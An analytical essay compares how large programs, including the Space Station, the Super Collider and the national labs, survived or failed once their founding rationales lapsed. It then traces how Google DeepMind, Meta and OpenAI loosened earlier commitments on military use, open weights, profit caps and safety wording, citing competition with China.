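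Sunk costs might explain part of the difference. Congress had already appropriated about $9 billion for the station, while the collider had used about $2 billion and was only a fifth complete. The collider's remaining costs were lower. It needed another $9 billion of its projected $11 billion total, while the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives* reported that the station bill authorized another $12.7 billion over seven years. But two projects are not enough to show whether past spending swayed anyone's vote.

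### Why Russia rescued the station

The Clinton administration was looking for a dramatic way to support Russia's new government, and Russian space officials had suggested merging the two countries' stations. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, list the political reasons for accepting. The project would:

- employ Russian engineers who might otherwise work on weapons for hostile governments
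- give Russian companies a reason to obey limits on missile exports
- build ties between the two countries' aerospace leaders
- bring foreign currency into Russia and show support for President Yeltsin
- let Russia keep one symbol of its status as a great power

In return, Russia promised to accept controls on missile exports and to cancel a $400 million order from India, according to The Independent.

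This rationale also changed the standard for judging the station's cost. Pike pointed out that the station and its Shuttle flights looked enormous beside other science projects but modest beside a defense budget more than 30 times as large. The United States would pay Russia about $400 million over four years for its help in the first phase, or roughly 3 percent of what the House had authorized for the station. The United States could have employed Russian engineers without a station, but Pike argued that Russia needed a partnership that respected its achievements, which aid alone would not provide.

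Russia's involvement cannot explain the vote of June 23, or the one five days later that the station survived by 220 to 196, because the United States and Russia had not yet agreed to merge their stations. Pike gave Russia partial credit for the comfortable Senate vote in September. But according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the Senate kept the station by 59 to 40 and, nine days later, kept the collider by 57 to 42, so a program did not need a Russian role to win in the Senate.

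In April 1994, both supporters and opponents of the space station in a House subcommittee attacked the plan to depend on Russia, but in June the House voted 278 to 155 to keep the station. FYI's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributes the victory to the Russian agreement, a cheaper design and heavy lobbying by the White House and NASA. The Russian agreement probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other two.

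In 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists in Russian affairs and security policy whether the partnership had worked. Some said it had helped keep missile experts in Russia and had moved companies from military to civilian work, but one noted that the industry had also made deals with Iraq and Iran in the 1990s. NASA paid for the assessment but left the editors independent.

The Shuttle's risk gave NASA another reason to want Russia in the station program. By NASA's own estimate, each flight had a 1 in 78 chance of catastrophe. With 80 flights scheduled during the decade, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle was about 64 percent. Pike thought Congress might never let the Shuttle fly again after another accident unless there was a station for it to serve. The next accident came in 2003, when the station was partly built, and Russian capsules kept the station staffed until the Shuttle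 returned.

### Why the collider found no partner

The collider's supporters also tried to find foreign partners. In early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter from Clinton asking Japan for $1 billion. Riordan (2016) quotes a White House memo of March 18 that opposed the letter because it might suggest that Clinton cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. The letter was never sent. The aim of helping Russia, which soon helped save the station, thus worked against the collider.

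Riordan thinks partners were hard to attract because officials had launched the project to restore American leadership and could hardly offer other countries an equal share. That goal also made it hard for physicists to shrink the project to save money. In 1990 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky suggested cutting the energy to 35 TeV, but a smaller machine would have given Congress reason to ask why Americans didn't just join the 14 TeV collider that Europe was planning.

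The collider also had few supporters in Washington. High-energy physics had only a few thousand researchers, and prominent physicists in other fields complained that the project would take money from their work. Texas wanted the jobs, which made it easier for opponents to call the project pork. Riordan estimated that building at a new site instead of beside Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago, added about $2 billion to the cost. The new laboratory also had to recruit a new management team, and Congress came to see the project as badly run.

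In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 to insist on ending the collider, as FYI reported, and this time the Senate gave way. The final bill included $640 million to shut it down.

Riordan concludes that the collider was too large for one country to build, and he treats the end of the Cold War as one of several causes of its cancellation. This seems more convincing than an explanation based only on the station having a new rationale and the collider lacking one, because the collider's costs would probably have threatened it anyway. But a foreign policy purpose like the station's might have given more members of Congress a reason to tolerate those costs. Physicists at Europe's collider discovered the Higgs boson, the main particle the Americans had hoped to find, in 2012.

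### Laboratories that change a piece at a time

The collider was unusual among American physics projects because it had no established laboratory behind it. In *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, Hallonsten and Heinze (2016) tried to explain why none of the civilian national laboratories in the United States or Germany had ever closed, although many had finished or lost their original missions. They distinguish four kinds of change. In *layering*, a laboratory adds new work to the old. In *conversion*, it uses existing equipment for something else. In *displacement*, new work replaces the old, and in *dismantling*, the old work ends without a replacement.

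The accelerators at SLAC, a laboratory in California, shifted from particle physics to X-ray research in small steps. The laboratory opened in the 1960s to study particles with a long, straight accelerator. In 1970 it began building a ring called SPEAR, where electrons traveling in a circle gave off intense X-rays. The X-rays were a by-product for particle physicists, but chemists and biologists could use them to study the structure of molecules. The laboratory let these scientists install instruments alongside the particle experiments. By the early 1990s the particle work at SPEAR had stopped and only the X-ray users remained. SLAC later turned a third of its original accelerator into an X-ray laser, which opened in 2009. It no longer runs any machine for particle physics. DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg, changed in much the same way.

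SLAC's mission changed gradually, so nobody there had to decide in a single year whether to close the laboratory or give it a new purpose. The change produced excellent science, including work that contributed to several Nobel Prizes, and does not seem to have put outsiders at much risk. A gradual change of rationale like this would matter more in a dangerous program.

Official justifications changed too. Westfall (2012), in *Institutional persistence and the material transformation of the US national labs*, finds that promoters had justified the largest projects by appealing to national security and the cultural benefits of a free society. From the 1990s, starting with an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, they emphasized practical uses instead.

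Hallonsten and Heinze studied two laboratories that succeeded, and they say researchers need to know more about ones that failed to adapt. They also left out seven laboratories that do weapons and other secret work, because an outsider cannot study them in the same way. Their title comes from David Packard, a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, who led a federal review of the laboratories and alarmed their directors by saying that "preservation of the laboratory is not a mission." For nuclear weapons expertise, Congress made it one about ten years later. The fates of the programs compared here were:

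| Program | Lapsed premise | Replacement rationale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | New Soviet weapons require new American designs and tests | Old warheads need expert care without tests | Continued at about the same cost, then grew |
| Missile defense | A shield can make Soviet missiles useless | Protection against limited strikes and "rogue states" | Continued; returned to a near-complete shield in 2025, with funding uncertain |
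| Space station | The West must outdo Soviet stations | Partnership with Russia | Completed |
| Super Collider | Congress will pay for American leadership in physics | None that won enough money or votes | Cancelled in 1993 |
| SLAC and DESY | Their own accelerators will keep finding new particles | X-rays for biology, chemistry and materials research | Continued on partly converted machines |

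## 2010 to 2026: Google DeepMind, Meta and the argument from competition

Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each once described conditions that would make its work acceptable and has since dropped or loosened them, though neither has lost its main goal the way the Shuttle lost its space station. DeepMind's founders wanted independent oversight and no military use, and Meta's chief executive wanted everybody to have the models. Both companies have cited competition, often with China, to defend later choices.

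### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hodson's 2019 company history, *DeepMind and Google*. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Hassabis expected it to help with cancer, climate change and energy. The founders also knew it might be dangerous. In 2011 Legg told the website LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

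Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control. The companies have not published the terms, so the evidence for what he obtained comes from press reports and recollections. TIME reports that DeepMind's leaders secured a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Suleyman recalls asking for an independent board of scientists, philosophers and public figures with the final say on how AI would be deployed. He explained that if DeepMind succeeded, Google's founders should not be able to use AGI "for their own purposes" (The Times of India's *When Mustafa Suleyman used his 'poker experience' to negotiate price*).

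One anonymous source told Hodson that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later post by Andreas Kirsch, who works at DeepMind, saying that the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and was then effectively abandoned by the company. Both accounts could be true, since the agreement could stay in force even if the board no longer meets.

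The founders kept negotiating for more independence, with one idea being to make DeepMind a nonprofit. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Verge Today. Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work (Fudzilla (2021)). He later argued that personal trust and a role in decisions were worth more than formal structures, because he expected a board would probably fail when a hard decision came. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, answers in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and shares and friendships at stake.

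DeepMind still has its original scientific goal. When asked in June 2026 how the founding vision was going, Hassabis said the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps" (Stanford GSB, 2026). But the founders had accepted Google's ownership on the premise that somebody other than Google's management would decide how to use AGI. By 2021, people inside the company were in a position to know that this premise was false, but the research continued.

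### Google's list of forbidden uses

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage to help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the main items were technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity. Later that year, Google withdrew from bidding on a $10 billion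 Pentagon contract, which Turner credits to the principles.

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post that did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's reporters identified the missing passage from screenshots of the earlier page (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

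One reason Hassabis and Manyika gave was that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025)).

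The first reason has some force, because a company that sells one general-purpose model to millions of customers cannot sort their uses in advance as easily as it can refuse a contract for drone footage. But this justifies only rewriting the list, not deleting it. The argument about democracies is harder to dismiss. Hassabis told staff in January 2026 that "It's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments" (Claw Times, citing a recording), and many people would rather have elected officials than technology executives decide how a country defends itself. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Turner, who grants that authoritarian states are a serious threat, objects that Google could have supplied the Pentagon with acceptable uses and refused the rest.

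Hassabis maintains that nothing has changed about Google's principles, and he is partly right. The company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially exceed its risks, and the 2018 principles contained almost the same test. But they also included fixed exclusions, which Google has since removed. Turner objects that a principle should be a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can argue themselves out of it later.

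### The classified contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". A DeepMind researcher said in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that senior managers had repeatedly told staff the company would not accept such terms. More than 600 employees had asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse.

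The contract includes a statement that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The legal experts Nolan consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) thought this placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request (The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*). In their letter, employees had warned that Google could not monitor its models on classified networks cut off from the internet (The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*).

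Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Refusing could also hurt the company, since the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for doing so. The domestic version of the competition argument is that the Pentagon would get a capable model whether or not Google signed. This is probably correct for each company separately. But when every company acts on it, their combined decisions make it true, and the Pentagon has no reason to offer better terms.

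Some internal limits seem to have survived. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, though he doubts that a review can weigh uses Google will never learn about. The founders' influence has shrunk further. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and that the new head of DeepMind reports directly to Pichai. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

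### Meta's case for giving its models away

Meta used to publish its leading Llama models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, even to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because many people could examine them and no single company would hold all the power. Openness also suited Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

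Zuckerberg also answered the objection that open models would help China. He argued that Chinese spies could steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly hurt American startups and universities. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta's license forbade military uses, but within days the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Meta said the spread of American open models would help the United States stay ahead of China.

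In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight", and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, but did not publish the weights. It said it hoped to open-source later versions.

This was less of a reversal than it seems, because Zuckerberg had said in a podcast interview in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities ever made that irresponsible. His statement resembled a stop condition, but he did not specify an ability or a test, so outsiders could not tell when a model had met it. Meta also had a commercial reason to change course, since its spending on AI would be hard to recover from a product that competitors could copy for free. In June 2025 it had paid $14.3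 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, and it was hiring researchers on very large pay packages.

Meta cited competition with China as a reason to publish its models, while other American companies cite it as a reason to keep theirs secret. Choosing between these policies on this basis requires evidence about who gains most from open weights.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

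The competition argument appears in many versions. Anthropic uses one to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous, while OpenAI's charter describes a case in which OpenAI would stop competing and help a rival. Vannevar Bush's warning to Roosevelt in 1942 had a similar form. The argument depends on three premises, and evidence could count against each of them:

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
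|---|---|
| Someone else would build it about as soon | Rivals rely on our discoveries, or are not trying to build the same thing |
| The world is safer if we have it | Our safeguards are no better than theirs, or we cannot control how buyers use it |
| Slowing down forfeits the lead | Our lead is longer than the pause, or rivals would slow down too |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose a careful company expects a rival to build a system with a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. If the company joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 10 percent risk. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk from 20 to 15 percent. But the new competition may make the rival hurry, and if the rival's risk rises above 30 percent, joining increases the overall risk. Even if the rival's risk stays at 20 percent,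 joining increases the overall risk if the rival, left alone, had less than a 75 percent chance of building the system. The calculation counts only the first system built, although whoever comes second will probably finish too.

### How far behind is China?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. Estimates of the remaining gap depend on the measure used. Stanford University's AI Index uses ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's rating was 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, 1.7 percent higher in February 2025 and 2.7 percent higher in March 2026. With top ratings near 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent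 of the time.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks instead. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. This method is probably the better guide to dangerous abilities, because people voting on everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters in hard technical work. Neither measure includes models that companies have not released.

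The seven-month gap gives the competition argument some support, since Chinese companies might pass American ones within a year if the Americans stopped for good. But the gap doesn't show how quickly China would advance without American companies to follow. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American ones, they would also slow down if the Americans did. DeepSeek's founder has said that his main problem is restrictions on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

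Critics also doubt that China is in the same race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first. In its August 2025 plan, the government emphasized spreading AI through industry and public services. However, DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence. The government could also change its priorities or have a secret program, as American analysts correctly suspected of the Soviet Union's weapons work in the 1970s.

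An American company's nearest competitors are other American companies, not Chinese ones. If Google stopped, OpenAI and Anthropic would carry on. This makes it more likely that somebody else would build the technology about as soon, but it changes the comparison in the second premise. Google would have to argue that the world is safer with its models than with Anthropic's, which is much harder than arguing that the world is safer with them than with the models of a company under Communist Party rule.

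### Is it safer if we have it?

Some evidence suggests that American models have better safeguards. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, but other researchers can repeat this kind of test. Defenders can add that courts, elections and a free press restrain what the American government does with AI.

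Those tests measure misuse by customers. They do not cover a government with a contractual right to have the filters changed, or a system its own developers cannot control. Being first may also provoke rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence could lead China to sabotage the project or retaliate. Wang took charge of Meta's superintelligence group a few months later.

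### Could anyone afford to slow down?

If China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, a two-month pause by all the leading American companies would cut the American lead to five months. A company that paused alone might fall behind its American competitors. The third premise is therefore much stronger for one company than for the country, and fear of China is a poor reason for American companies to refuse a joint pause of a few months.

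Hassabis proposed something close to this in July 2026. He called for a standards body within the US government to test frontier models, which companies would at first submit voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. Another critic, Aaron Scher, doubted that such a body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and argued for a long-term international treaty.

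## 2015 to 2026: OpenAI's stated purposes

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders explained why they wanted to build a technology they thought could do great harm. OpenAI has since restated its purpose many times, in announcements, a charter and yearly tax returns, so outsiders can check what became of the original reasons.

### The premises of 2015

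In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought AI might one day match people at almost every intellectual task, and that its benefits and dangers were equally hard to imagine. They wanted the world to have a leading laboratory by then that would put everyone's interests ahead of its own. They said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The announcement only hints at a fear of one company dominating AI, but Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the founders shared a concern about any one person or for-profit company controlling it.

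This rationale depends on roughly three premises:

1. A nonprofit at the front of the field can help keep advanced AI out of the control of one company or person.
2. Publishing research openly spreads the benefits of AI without adding too much danger.
3. Donations can pay for a laboratory at the front of the field.

### Donations were not enough

Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. As they expected, OpenAI spent only about $11 million in 2016, $29 million in 2017 and $52 million in 2018, according to tax data in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. It took in about $97 million over those three years, less than a tenth of the pledge.

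By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, wanted control. The others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow "much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars.

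When OpenAI couldn't afford the computing power for the largest models as a nonprofit, it could have studied other organizations' models instead of becoming a business. But OpenAI had ruled this out in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, arguing that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The third premise had failed, and OpenAI gave up its independence from investors to stay at the front of the field.

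The new company, OpenAI LP, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI wrote that its "day-to-day work is not changing". It said it would focus on technology instead of commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI.

In its 2021 tax return, reproduced in Intellispect's *Openai Inc*, OpenAI reported that it had removed the waiting list for developers seeking to use its GPT-3 model. Yet when it applied for its tax exemption, it had told the tax authorities that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI now believes products are the best way to pursue its mission, and that it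 offers many of them free.

### Why the profit cap went

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Two years later he proposed dropping it. He explained in a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort".

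The new argument addresses a concern about fairness. How much a company's investors can keep matters a great deal if that company might earn a large share of the world's income, and less if several companies divide the market. But the argument does not address the safety reason from 2023, because a company with close rivals has at least as much incentive to release a dangerous system early.

Investors were also pressing for the change. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured.

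OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. On October 28 OpenAI added a notice to Altman's 2023 essay that its account of the structure was out of date. The notice appears in Longterm Wiki's copy, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

The 74 percent that Gioino writes the foundation gave up was ownership, not control. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, a tax return that Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, still describes the foundation as the governing body. The foundation may have the legal power to overrule the investors, but OpenAI now depends on their money far more than it did in 2019.

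### Openness and shared control

OpenAI gradually gave up the premise about open research. It warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months. In February 2023 Altman wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He said OpenAI would now try to share access to its systems safely instead of releasing everything.

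OpenAI was open about this change of mind and had a plausible reason for it. But a company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep them secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, though he credited it with teaching OpenAI to release systems in stages so that society could adapt. OpenAI's latest models can do far more harm than GPT-2 could, so it can admit that mistake and still keep them closed without contradicting itself.

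The premise about control has held up best, since several companies now compete and none dominates. Altman's concern in 2026 was that "a small handful of companies", which would include OpenAI, might control superintelligence. His main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also says the future is safer if power is widely spread. But customers use a model on terms the company sets and can change, so wide access is a weaker protection than shared control. Altman partly concedes this by adding that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone.

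### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also contained something close to a stop condition. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

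OpenAI itself would have had to judge a rival's values, caution and chances of success, so outsiders could not easily have said when the promise applied. The promise also worked best if one project was clearly ahead. If three careful rivals each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66 percent. But no single rival would reach the threshold, so in a crowded race like this OpenAI might never have had to stop.

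OpenAI repeated the commitment in 2019, when it said it was willing to merge with another organization even if its investors got nothing, and Altman cited it again in 2023. In April 2026 he left it out of "Our principles", as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Instead, he wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". His statement allows for a pause, which the Charter's promise did not mention, but it specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival.

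In the same essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. He did not mention the old promise, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. OpenAI may regard the old promise as still in force and the essay as an addition to it.

### When "safely" appeared and disappeared

American nonprofits describe their mission every year on a tax return called Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that the tax authorities can use this description to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reported in Claims Journal (2026) that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission in the return covering 2024.

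The word first appeared in OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 and was also in the form for 2023, so it lasted two years. Press accounts disagree about when it was introduced. Willison correctly dates it to 2022, while Gioino writes that it was in every earlier return, but the mission for 2021 does not contain it.

| Return for | Change in the stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", help the world build safe AI, and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
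| 2018 | The sentence about sharing openly is gone |
| 2020 | "As a whole" is gone |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | The AI now "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI left the wording alone in 2017, 2019 and 2023. That makes six versions but only five changes, one fewer than Gioino's headline claims.

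Every OpenAI mission statement from 2016 to 2023 mentioned building safe AI. The 2024 edit removed all mention of safety, along with the phrase about financial return. Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

The wording alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence as its public mission since the Charter of 2018, so it may have changed the tax form only to match. The same return also still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity" in a passage about a new safety committee. Ebrahim's stronger argument, which does not depend on OpenAI's motives, is that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it.

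The word "safely" also appeared before the tax returns, in a copy of the founding announcement that Conn (2015) published in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement. In that copy, the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible". OpenAI may have edited the page later or sent out a slightly different draft.

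The years on OpenAI's tax returns can mislead, because OpenAI signs each return about eleven months after the end of the year it covers. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021), for example, was signed in November 2021 but covers 2020. The return without the sentence on openness covers 2018 but dates from November 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. The return of November 2024 still included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", after Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The phrase was arguably true of the nonprofit, whose income was about $5 million in 2023, but not of the company it controlled. Anyone relying on the tax returns would have learned of the largest changes late.

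### Build early, then build more

Altman also gave a reason for hurrying that did not depend on rivals. He wrote in February 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a surplus of computing power that a new AI system could suddenly use.

The argument starts from the fact that manufacturers make more and better chips every year, whether or not anybody knows how to build AGI. If developers learned how to build it only after a long delay, they could immediately run it on an enormous stock of chips, and its abilities might jump before anyone could react. If they learned early, they would soon run out of chips, and further progress would have to wait for manufacturers to make more.

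Suppose the first such system needs 100,000 chips, and the number of chips in the world doubles each year. If developers build it when only 100,000 chips exist, they will need more than three years to make it ten times larger, but if a million already exist, they can do that immediately.

This reasoning assumes AI developers do not affect how fast chips accumulate. But Altman was soon trying to raise money for chip manufacturing, and OpenAI was buying as much computing power as it could. If these efforts made the number of chips quadruple each year, the same tenfold increase would take about 20 months. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his chip plans contradict his argument for building early.

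In April 2026 Altman acknowledged that it looked "weird" for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. He said OpenAI did so because it believed in "universal prosperity". In his account, cheap and plentiful AI would let people create more value and make scientific discoveries, and this required a great deal of infrastructure and much lower costs. He did not mention the danger of a surplus.

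OpenAI could defend both positions by pointing out that an overhang consists of unused computing power, so a developer that uses every chip as soon as it arrives leaves no surplus for a later system to exploit. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a data center that answers customers' questions could be switched to running thousands of copies of an AI researcher. Even chips in constant use could therefore allow a sudden jump. The size of the jump would depend on how quickly a developer could switch the chips over and whether it would give up the income from customers.

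Some readers doubted the argument from the start, including a LessWrong commenter who suspected that Altman had found a justification for something he already wanted to do. The later spending fits that suspicion, but Altman may also have sincerely believed the argument in 2023 and then come to care more about making AI cheap. Whatever his motives, either the argument was sound and OpenAI's purchases of computing power carry a safety risk that he did not weigh in April 2026, or it was unsound and OpenAI has lost one of its reasons for building AGI early.

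### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, asking a court to rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland in May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that he had filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft for aiding the breach. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

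Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. His lawyers argued that after 2019 Altman and his colleagues treated the nonprofit as a "shell", moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and open-source software and enriched investors and insiders. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

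OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that his donations had no conditions attached, so he had no trust to enforce. They called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, because Musk had started his own for-profit AI company, xAI, a year and a half before he sued.

If Musk supported a for-profit arm in 2017, he can hardly call its existence a betrayal. He could still object to how large it became and how little of its value went to the nonprofit, and the verdict doesn't settle that question. The jury apparently believed that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. Time limits on lawsuits are awkward when a purpose changes gradually, because someone who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but may be too late if they wait to see where the changes lead.

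### Limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

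Parts of this are old. In the February 2023 essay, Altman had suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to slow the growth of the computing power used to create new models. He had also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, also from 2023, that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems. More recently, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for common safety standards, arguing that laboratories could not handle the risks alone (Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*).

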